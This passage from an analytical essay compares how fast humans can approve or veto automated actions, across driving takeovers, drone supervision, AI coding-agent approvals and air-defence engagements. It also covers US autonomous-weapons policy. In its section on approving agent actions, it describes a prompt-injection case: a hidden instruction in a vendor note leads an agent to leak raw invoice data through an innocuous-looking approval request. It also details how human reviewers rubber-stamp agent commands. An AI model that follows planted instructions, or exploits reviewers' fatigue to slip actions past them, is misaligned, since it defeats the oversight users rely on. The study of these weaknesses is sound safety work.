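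An answer that arrives within half a second shows that someone was present and pressed a button. The person can't have read a 20-word request in that time, because reading it takes 5 seconds at four words a second. An operator who has followed the situation for ten minutes and is waiting for one last condition can still give a considered approval in half a second. Someone who has just arrived at the console can't, because they haven't followed the situation.

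### Drivers who take back control

Researchers have studied how quickly drivers regain awareness of their situation when a self-driving car reaches its limits and hands back control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees.

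An analysis of 520 cases found that drivers needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take control of an automated car, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Many of the manufacturers' drivers were probably testing the cars and already watching the road, while volunteers in experiments are often busy with another task when the request to take over comes.

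A driver who has pressed the takeover button may not yet be in control of the car. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* timed the two stages separately. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, or about 7 seconds in all. Pressing the button took from 1.95 to 5.55 seconds, but the time to regain control varied much more, from 0.05 to 21.2 seconds.

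Drivers also take their time when nothing is urgent. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A few drivers in such studies are much slower than the rest, so if a car allows only the average time, some drivers will not have control when they need it.

People respond sooner when given less time, but less well. Liang and colleagues report that drivers under a tight time limit tend to overreact, which can put them in serious danger. More time makes takeovers safer up to a point, after which there is little further gain, and drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer.

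Some cars on the road allow far less time than that. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations that their steering systems couldn't handle. On average, the alerts telling the driver to take over came 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. A driver who needed the average 2.72 seconds would have acted more than two seconds too late. These cars formally rely on a human to step in, but only a driver who was already prepared to steer could do so in time.

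### Supervisors who do not notice

A driver gets a loud warning about one car. Someone who supervises several machines may not realise that one of them needs help.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew themselves but needed help when plans changed. The researchers divided the time that the drones spent waiting into three parts:

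- Operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to deal with a drone after selecting it.
- Drones waited 35 seconds in a queue while the operator dealt with another one.
- Drones waited 263.7 seconds because the operator had not noticed that they needed anything.

The simulation ran several times faster than real time, and the paper does not specify whether these averages are for single events or whole sessions. The times in seconds are therefore a poor guide to delays in a real control room, but the proportions are informative. Failure to notice caused 63 per cent of the waiting in sessions with few unexpected events and 72 per cent in sessions with many. A queue formula would account for only the 35 seconds.

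Staffing a post around the clock does not by itself guarantee a prompt answer. All the operators in the experiment were at their screens throughout, but a second paper on it, Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describes one who left a drone circling over a target for nearly five minutes before he realised that it had stopped following the plan.

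### Approving an agent's actions

Approving an AI agent's action usually takes longer than taking over from a self-driving car, because the approver has to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) timed 80 volunteers as they each made 12 approval decisions. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to object.

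Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Median time | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 10.0% |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 14.2% |

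More information made reviewers slower but more accurate. Reviewers seem to have been faster and approved fewer unsafe actions with the last screen than with the log, although the difference in unsafe approvals was small enough to be due to chance. Reviewers may have been unusually alert, because half of the actions they saw were unsafe.

The break-even rule shows when the last screen is worth its extra time. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and each caught error avoids 100 units of harm. The short description catches 45 per cent of errors, so it avoids 0.9 units per request. The last screen catches 75.8 per cent and avoids 1.52 units, but takes 17 seconds longer. It is the better choice if each minute of waiting causes less than about 2.2 units of harm. Between 2.2 and 3.3 units, the short description is better, and above 3.3 neither is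 worth the wait. This calculation treats median times as averages and ignores the harm from rejecting legitimate actions, which happened more often with the last screen.

### An approver who has to be called

All these experiments began with the person already in place. An approver who is asleep or in a meeting has to answer the phone, get to a computer and log in before they can start reading. The table adds an assumed five minutes for this to the reading times that Hossain and colleagues measured. The other rows use results from the two-choice reaction test and the driving studies.

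| Where the approver starts | What the time covers | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Watching, with their mind made up | Choosing between two buttons | 0.4 s |
| At the controls, perhaps doing something else | A driver's first deliberate action | 2.7 s |
| At the controls, perhaps doing something else | A driver's return to full control | 7 s |
| At the screen, with a new request | Reading and judging the request | 16 to 39 s |
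| Five minutes away | Getting to the screen, then reading and judging | 5 min 16 s to 5 min 39 s |

Fifteen seconds of slack, as in the earlier missile example, is usually enough for the first three but not for someone who has to read a new request. For the approver who is five minutes away, reading and judging take up at most about a tenth of the wait, so a better approval screen would hardly shorten it. Having someone on duty would remove nearly all of the wait.

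### Automation bias

A person who has enough time may still approve a mistake because a computer recommended it. This tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it is called automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

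The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so even they caught fewer than half of the errors. The rates in a real clinic could differ, since the suggestions came from the researchers and an unusually large share of them were wrong.

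People follow such advice even when the stakes seem very high. In simulations reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians. They reversed their own identifications when a robot disagreed, although it disagreed at random. Nobody was in real danger, so real operators might be more careful.

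Clinicians sometimes accept incorrect AI advice even when they trust it less. In a pilot study of mostly nurses, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants gave incorrect recommendations lower trust ratings but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgement and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. The dermatologists were specialists doing a familiar task, which may explain the difference.

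Warning people that an AI can be wrong may help them make fewer errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants judged whether images contained more dark or light cells, with advice from an AI. The AI was wrong about one type of image, in which 40 per cent of the cells were dark and 60 per cent light. Participants who knew nothing about its accuracy made errors on 29 per cent of those images, compared with 20 per cent for those who had read that it was right 80 per cent of the time and 13 per cent for those who had read that it was wrong 20 per cent of the time. The two descriptions mean the same thing, so the wording may have mattered, although results varied widely between individuals. Operators can read such a warning in training, so it takes no time during an emergency.

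### Approval fatigue in coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents now give more approvals than almost anyone else. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 per cent of the commands were safe. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands, though some of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted a different approach.

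A better test is to plant an error and see how many people catch it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study, and partway through each session replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. They caught about 17 per cent of the commands planted early in a session and about 5 per cent of those planted after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users.

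The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, and its catch rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans since 14 August 2026. It has also reduced interruptions, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between them.

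These results support the objection that a person who always agrees adds only delay. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. If every command had needed approval from both, the catch rate would have risen only from the classifier's 89.0 per cent to 89.6 per cent.

Approvals can add many hours of delay for each error caught. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each approval takes 8 seconds, people with the testers' overall catch rate would spend about 16 hours on approvals for every dangerous command they stopped. At the 5 per cent catch rate late in a session, they would spend about 44 hours.

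However, people catch many errors under better conditions. Reviewers in the study by Hossain and colleagues caught 45 to 76 per cent of unsafe actions, depending on the screen. If the best screen kept its catch rate when only one action in 1,000 was dangerous, reviewers would spend about 12 hours per catch, compared with the testers' 16 hours, even though each decision takes four times as long. The 12-hour figure is optimistic because the catch rate would probably fall if dangerous actions were that rare. Still, faster confirmations can increase the total time people spend per error caught if people also become less careful.

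Records of real accidents show that too many requests can also lead people to stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request had included too little information for the user to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user can't see what the script will do.

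Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These figures are consistent with the experiment's results, although they are not rates for ordinary use and people may choose different modes for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

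### Three arrangements compared

The person does not have to approve every action as it comes up. Cummings and Mitchell reproduce Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale of automation, which has ten levels from fully manual to fully automatic. At level 5, the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the action, called a veto window, before the computer goes ahead. A third arrangement is approval in advance, or pre-authorisation, such as the missile-defence exception that Anthropic says it offered the Pentagon.

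| Arrangement | Time on the critical path | If nobody answers | What the person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The whole confirmation, with no upper limit | Nothing happens | Any action they recognise as wrong |
| Veto window | The length of the window, less any part that overlaps with other steps | The action goes ahead | An action they recognise as wrong before the window closes |
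| Approval in advance | A software check that the conditions hold | The action goes ahead if the conditions hold | Whole classes of action, but not a single mistake within an approved class |

A veto window can be slower than approval. If the system must wait the full 30 seconds whenever nobody objects, it takes longer than approving a short description, which has a median time of 16.3 seconds. But the veto window's delay has a known maximum, even if the operator is away or has not noticed the request.

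The window can also run while the system is doing something else. In the drone experiment, three of the 12 operators used a version in which the drones armed and fired by themselves. A veto box appeared up to 30 seconds before each scheduled action, so the window did not have to delay the strike.

A short veto window may close before the reviewer has understood the request. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, median decision times for the two screens that showed the most information were 33.2 and 38.6 seconds. With a 30-second window, more than half of those decisions would have come after the action had gone ahead. A reviewer could veto anything doubtful first and read it afterwards, but this would also stop more legitimate actions.

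In the drone experiment, commanders sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and the operator then had to stop the attack. Operators wrongly destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet ones. Those with the veto window made more of these errors than those at the two intermediate levels of automation, and Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias. But operators at the lowest level, who worked from a plain table of times, also made more errors, which automation bias does not explain. With only three people in each group, the differences were not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless conclude that a veto window may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, because a mistake would be so serious.

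Experienced users of coding agents seem to prefer something like a veto without a fixed time window. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), they turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Routine actions are not delayed, but this approach works only if someone is watching and the action can still be stopped or undone.

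Approval in advance adds the least delay of the three when the action is needed. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* reports that rules written as program code took about 1 ms to check in tests on physical devices. The person approving can think without time pressure, but has to predict which actions will be needed and which conditions make them safe.

People often avoid making that commitment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

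| Arrangement | Requests per person | Total time per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 60% |
| Review by a model, with some requests to the user | 10.0 | 120 s | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 129 s | 40% |

Approving every action took about 8 seconds per request. The third group's total time, including the time spent setting rules, was not reliably lower than the first group's. The rules would probably save more time in a longer session, because people set them only once.

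The rules blocked fewer unrequested actions mainly because participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The "ask" rules sent 199 unrequested actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. The "allow" and "never" rules handled another 46 automatically, blocking 31 of them. People who choose "never" are probably more cautious than others, so this doesn't prove that firm rules lead to better decisions.

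In an emergency, an "ask" rule has the same drawback as approval before each action, because the system has to wait for someone to answer. Only "allow" and "never" rules avoid that wait, and participants chose them for fewer than one rule in five.

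## Air defence

Yan's volunteers rarely set a firm "allow" rule, but air defence crews have used them for decades. A fast missile can leave a warship with a few seconds to spare, so commanders decide in advance what the ship's weapons may shoot at. The time left for any further check depends on when the crew first sees the missile, how fast it flies and how long the other steps take.

### The steps of an engagement

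Armed forces call the whole process of shooting at a target an engagement. It has six steps:

1. A radar or another sensor detects an object.
2. Software links several detections into a track, which gives the object's position, course and speed.
3. The crew and the software identify the object from its flight path, from flight plans and from its reply to a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF).
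4. A person, or a rule that someone set earlier, decides whether to fire.
5. The interceptor flies to the target.
6. The crew or the software checks whether it hit and, if there is time, fires again.

Most of these steps can't start until the previous one finishes, but some overlap. A launcher can get ready while the crew is still identifying the target. Crews can also order many types of interceptor to destroy themselves in flight, so a check that continues after launch can prevent a mistake without delaying the shot.

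### The window against a low-flying missile

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. The distance at which a ship's radar can first see it is roughly:

radar horizon in kilometres = 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in metres

The formula treats the Earth as a sphere, on which the distance to the horizon from a height *h* is about √(2 × Earth's radius × *h*). The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by using a radius one third larger than the Earth's, about 8,500 km. This gives a horizon distance of 4.12√*h* km, with *h* in metres. The radar can detect the missile once the distance between them falls to the sum of their horizon distances.

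For a radar on a 20-metre mast and a missile flying 5 metres above the water, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km.

| Missile speed | Time from the horizon to the ship | Distance flown during a 50 ms check | Share of the time used by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 92 s | 15 m | 0.05% |
| 1,000 m/s | 28 s | 50 m | 0.2% |
| 1,700 m/s | 16 s | 85 m | 0.3% |

Eighty-five metres sounds like a lot to give away, but the missile still has more than 27 km to fly.

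Many anti-ship missiles fly at around 300 m/s, and a few supersonic ones reach roughly 1,000 m/s at low level. The last row is a deliberately harsh case. A missile flying at 1,700 m/s, about five times the speed of sound, would meet enormous drag and heat just above the waves, so real missiles that fast fly much higher for most of their route. At an altitude of 20 km, such a missile would come over the horizon 600 km away and take almost six minutes to arrive. A radar may not be powerful enough to detect it at that distance, and echoes from waves can hide a sea-skimming missile even after it crosses the horizon, so real windows can be shorter than those the formula gives.

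Better sensors gain far more time than faster checks. Raising the mast from 20 to 30 metres adds 4 km to the radar horizon. At the highest speed, 1,700 m/s, this gives 2.4 more seconds of warning, enough for nearly 50 checks of 50 ms each. A radar aircraft at 8,000 metres could in principle see the low-flying missile from about 380 km away, which gives almost four minutes of warning even at that speed.

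### How much slack remains

The crew cannot use the whole window to decide. The times below are invented but plausible. The software needs 5 seconds to form a reliable track and 3 seconds to assign and launch an interceptor, which flies at 1,000 m/s. The interceptor has to hit the missile at least 2 km from the ship, because debris from a closer hit could still cause damage. A second shot needs another 5 seconds: 2 to see that the first one missed, 1 to launch and 2 to fly.

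| Missile speed | Time until the missile is 2 km away | Slack with one shot | Slack with time for a second shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 85.5 s | 75.5 s | 69.0 s |
| 1,000 m/s | 25.6 s | 15.6 s | 5.6 s |
| 1,700 m/s | 15.1 s | 5.1 s | None (8.4 s too short) |

The slack in the last column shrinks quickly because the first interceptor has to meet the missile farther out and so fly for longer. At the highest speed, the interceptor would have to hit the missile 10.5 km from the ship to leave time for another attempt.

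A 50 ms check fits wherever there is any spare time. So does a button press, which takes about 0.4 seconds if the operator is already watching and has decided. An operator who must read and judge a new request needs 16 to 39 seconds and would be in time only against the slowest missile. Against a missile travelling at 1,700 m/s, the second shot is impossible even without a safeguard, so the crew would have to fire two interceptors together.

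A delay can also reduce the chance of interception without ruling it out. Against the missile at 1,000 m/s, a 10-second confirmation leaves time for one shot but not for two. If each interceptor independently has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, two shots have a 91 per cent chance of at least one hit. The confirmation would then lower the chance of success from 91 to 70 per cent, unless the crew fired both interceptors at once.

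### Intercontinental missiles

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. According to the US Missile Defense Agency, the middle part of the flight, when the warhead coasts through space, can last up to 20 minutes. The warhead travels at about 7 km a second, so it covers 350 metres during a 50 ms check, four times as far as the fast missile in the table. But the check takes less than a twenty-thousandth of those 20 minutes. A trained crew has time to confirm the attack and often to shoot more than once.

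The window is much shorter if the defence tries to hit the missile while its engines are still burning. The American Physical Society's 2003 study of such defences used burn times of about four minutes for liquid-fuelled missiles and three for solid-fuelled ones. If satellites need 45 seconds to detect a solid-fuelled missile and establish its course, and an interceptor needs 90 seconds to reach it, 45 seconds are left. A person reading an unfamiliar request would use most of that time, while a filter would use about 0.1 per cent of it. Michael's 90-second example resembles this case more closely than the defence of a city against a warhead in mid-flight.

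### Fire-control software and language models

Dedicated fire-control software, not a chatbot, forms the track, predicts where the missile will be, chooses a launcher and steers the interceptor. Engineers write it to finish each calculation by a fixed deadline, and a filter for harmful text would serve no purpose in it.

A language model would be a poor choice for that work even without safeguards. At the 19 ms per token that Wei and colleagues measured, a 50-token answer takes almost a second. In that time, the fastest missile in the table flies 1.6 km. It would fly only another 43 metres during a 25 ms filter on the answer. Smaller or faster models would reduce the delay, but the crew would still need a reason to replace software that already does the job in milliseconds.

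Language models are more useful for work that takes minutes or days, such as summarising intelligence reports, comparing defence plans and searching maintenance records. A wrongful refusal during this work could leave a commander with a worse plan, but it would not slow an interceptor that other software already controls.

*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain, the linked steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If the chain's designers had a language model pick targets and made firing wait for its answer, the delays from both the model and its filter would count against the slack.

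### Automatic modes

Close-in guns, a ship's last defence against missiles, have the least time to act. The US Navy's Phalanx combines a radar with a rapid-firing 20 mm gun, and it can search for, evaluate, track and shoot at a target without outside help. Its range is roughly 1.5 km, which a missile covers in 5 seconds at 300 m/s and 1.5 seconds at 1,000 m/s, so nobody could judge each target separately. The crew decides earlier, when it switches the gun to automatic.

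Aegis, which controls the radar and missiles on US cruisers and destroyers, lets the crew choose how much the system does by itself. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted its first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the options in *Army of None* (2018). Officers write "doctrine statements", which set out the speed, height, direction and other features that make an object a threat. Depending on the mode, a person approves each shot or the ship fires by itself at anything that fits the description. Aegis also has a switch that blocks all firing until someone turns it. The doctrine statements are an example of pre-authorisation, and checking an object against them takes a computer almost no time.

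Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile system, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to an engineering psychologist who first worked on it in the late 1970s and wrote about it for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the operator has to approve an engagement. In automatic mode, the system goes ahead unless the operator stops it, and the operator has until launch to do so.

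Automatic modes make mistakes that a person might catch. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri fired chaff, a cloud of metallic strips, to confuse an incoming missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

### US rules on autonomous weapons

Some officers have believed that US policy requires a person to authorise every shot. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that under the existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". The policy does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, as the defence website War on the Rocks also points out.

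Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders can exercise that judgement before an attack by choosing where, when and against what a system may fire.

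Most new autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval from senior officials, one before formal development and another before the forces receive them. The directive exempts several groups of weapons from this review, including those that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave very little time or involve more weapons than a crew could handle one by one. An operator must supervise these defensive weapons and be able to stop them, and they may select only materiel targets, such as missiles and drones, not people.

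The 2012 version exempted only crewed bases and the onboard defences of crewed platforms. The 2023 version added the defence of drones and uncrewed ships, and networked defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from what it protects. The exemption clearly covers Michael's other example, defending a sleeping base against a swarm of drones. It is limited to local defence, so a space-based shield for the whole country would probably need the senior review.

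The review and the exemption do not change the time available during an attack, because officials do their work before the weapon enters service. Exempt weapons must still follow the other rules, including those requiring realistic testing, trained operators and controls for switching functions off. The Department of Defense imposes one check that can delay a shot. A system that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must either stop or get more input from an operator. The commander of a ship defending itself can set those limits wide enough that the rule seldom applies.

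*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, so details of the 2023 text may no longer be current. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend.

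Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week later to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks of a quick rewrite. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to "friendly fire and civilian harm incidents". Gallego added that an adversary might deliberately trigger such an incident by deceiving a system the Pentagon had fielded too quickly, hoping that the host country would then restrict US bases or flights. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on one set of proposals in Congress, and the Institute for Law & AI lists autonomous weapons among the subjects of the draft 2027 defence bill.

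People use the same words for different things, which is part of the difficulty. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions but keeping their basic structure.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and flew towards the ship. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

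Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's formal investigation, which compared the crew's memories with the data that Aegis had recorded. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. He had intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but waited until it was about 10. At the airliner's speed, this gave the crew roughly another minute and a half.

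The extra time did not help, because the captain kept receiving wrong information. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the recordings show it climbed throughout. One operator had also reported a military transponder code, although the airliner was sending a civilian one. The investigators thought his equipment had probably picked up the military code from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

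The ship had better information. The airliner climbed to about 13,500 feet in seven and a half minutes, or some 300 feet every ten seconds, so anyone comparing two altitude readings taken ten seconds apart could have seen that it was climbing. But the large display in front of the captain did not show altitude, and the smaller readouts did not show whether the aircraft was rising or falling. A program that compared the spoken reports with the radar track could have raised an alarm in milliseconds.

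Most of the radio warnings to Flight 655 went out on a military distress frequency, which airliners do not monitor. In its own inquiry, the International Civil Aviation Organization found that the US warships had no equipment for listening to ordinary air traffic control, where they would have heard the airliner's crew talking normally to the ground.

Fogarty's report says that time pressure played a significant part. It left Rogers little opportunity to check what he heard while he was also directing a gun battle. With more time, he might have been able to look at the readouts himself. But the captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, watched the same aircraft in the same minutes and decided that it was not a threat. He was not fighting gunboats, so he could give the aircraft more attention.

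The disaster complicates the case both for and against automation. A person made the decision to fire, after more than three minutes, so human confirmation did not prevent the error. The investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. However, the radar could not have shown him what the aircraft's pilots intended to do, and an automatic mode with badly chosen rules might have fired sooner.

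### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, and killed both crew members. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, and the fighter's pilot attacked the system's radar.

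The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the aircraft's IFF had failed and that the American Patriot crew was inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped to identify the aircraft (The Register, 2004). According to the Ministry of Defence's accident summary, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its descent looked like an attack on the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

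More time would probably have saved the Tornado. The ministry concluded that if the Patriot crew had held its fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew could not know that, and waiting could have killed them if the track had been a real missile.

Better information would have removed the dilemma. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had to reach headquarters by radio through another battery. With a working link to people who knew which aircraft were coming home, the crew could have resolved the dilemma within the minute. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, covering types from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have had.

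The F/A-18C shootdown was a different kind of failure. In Scharre's account, the operators saw what looked like a ballistic missile and received an order to make their launchers ready. The order did not tell them to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready was enough to launch the missiles. The people involved believed they still had a decision to make. They needed a clear display of the system's mode and a separate step before launch more than they needed extra time.

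The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined all three incidents and published a summary of its classified report. According to MIT Technology Review, the board found that the IFF system "performed very poorly" and that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that tracked friendly aircraft. The planes' crews could in principle have told the batteries to hold their fire. SpaceNews reports that the board thought Patriot had too much autonomy and wanted troops to have a greater role in choosing targets.

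Exercises in the region had already shown that Patriot positively identified too few aircraft, according to an Army briefing that Government Executive obtained and described in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that it "remains puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" for a lasting repair.

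The Army briefing recommended manual operation, better communications and safe areas marked out in advance for friendly aircraft. It also said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". In air defence, "autonomous" usually describes batteries that have lost contact with their headquarters, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had nearly done so. If the briefing used the term that way, the recommendation concerns getting information to the crew as well as who fires.

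### The case for automatic fire

The military case for automatic engagement is strongest when many missiles arrive together. Suppose eight missiles at 1,000 m/s come over the horizon at once, and an operator needs 3 seconds to approve each shot. The eighth approval comes after 24 seconds, but the slack for a single shot is 15.6 seconds, so the operator would be too late for the last three missiles even without making a mistake. By switching on an automatic mode, the operator can approve the defence against the whole raid in one decision.

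Leaving a ship's automatic weapon off can also be deadly. In May 1987, a year before the Vincennes disaster, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. The memory of that attack was one of the pressures on Rogers and his crew. By contrast, in January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile of the ship in the Red Sea, US officials told CNN.

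The risk of losing communications gives planners another reason to want automatic weapons. War on the Rocks argues that these weapons are becoming critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable links. A weapon that needs approval from a distant headquarters cannot fire if the enemy is jamming the connection. This matters less for a ship or a battery whose operators sit beside the launcher controls, though the Tornado case shows that they may still need the link to identify their target.

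The Defense Science Board wrote that Patriot's automatic operation was "a design that would be needed for heavy missile attacks". Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the board judged the system a "substantial success" overall. Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. But Iraq's attacks were light, and friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

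The break-even rule shows why the same setting can be wrong in one war and right in another. Assume for simplicity that shooting down a friendly aircraft does as much harm as letting one missile through. A check is then worthwhile if:

increase in the chance of missing a real missile < share of friendly aircraft the check saves × (friendly aircraft shot down without it ÷ real missiles)

In Iraq the ratio was two friendly aircraft to nine missiles. If a missed missile did as much harm as the loss of an aircraft, a check that saved half of the aircraft would have been worth having as long as it raised the chance of missing each missile by less than 11 percentage points. If Iraq had fired 100 missiles and friendly losses had stayed the same, the limit would have been 1 point. If a missed missile did ten times as much harm as the loss of an aircraft, the limit in the actual war would have been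 about 1.1 points.

Eleven targets are too few for a precise estimate, and nobody measured how many missiles a slower Patriot would have missed. The calculation still supports changing the firing mode as the threat changes. A battery could require approval when there are few attacks and many friendly aircraft, then switch to automatic fire when a barrage begins. Safe corridors for friendly aircraft would already be in the software. The crew would need to practise the switch, and the screen would have to show which mode is on.

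## Cyber response

Unlike a Patriot crew, which is at its screens when a missile appears, a security team may be asleep when an intruder enters its network. The fastest intruders reach a second machine in less than a minute, while defenders can take more than a day to shut them out. Safeguards such as a filter or a quick approval take up very little of that time.

### Breakout time

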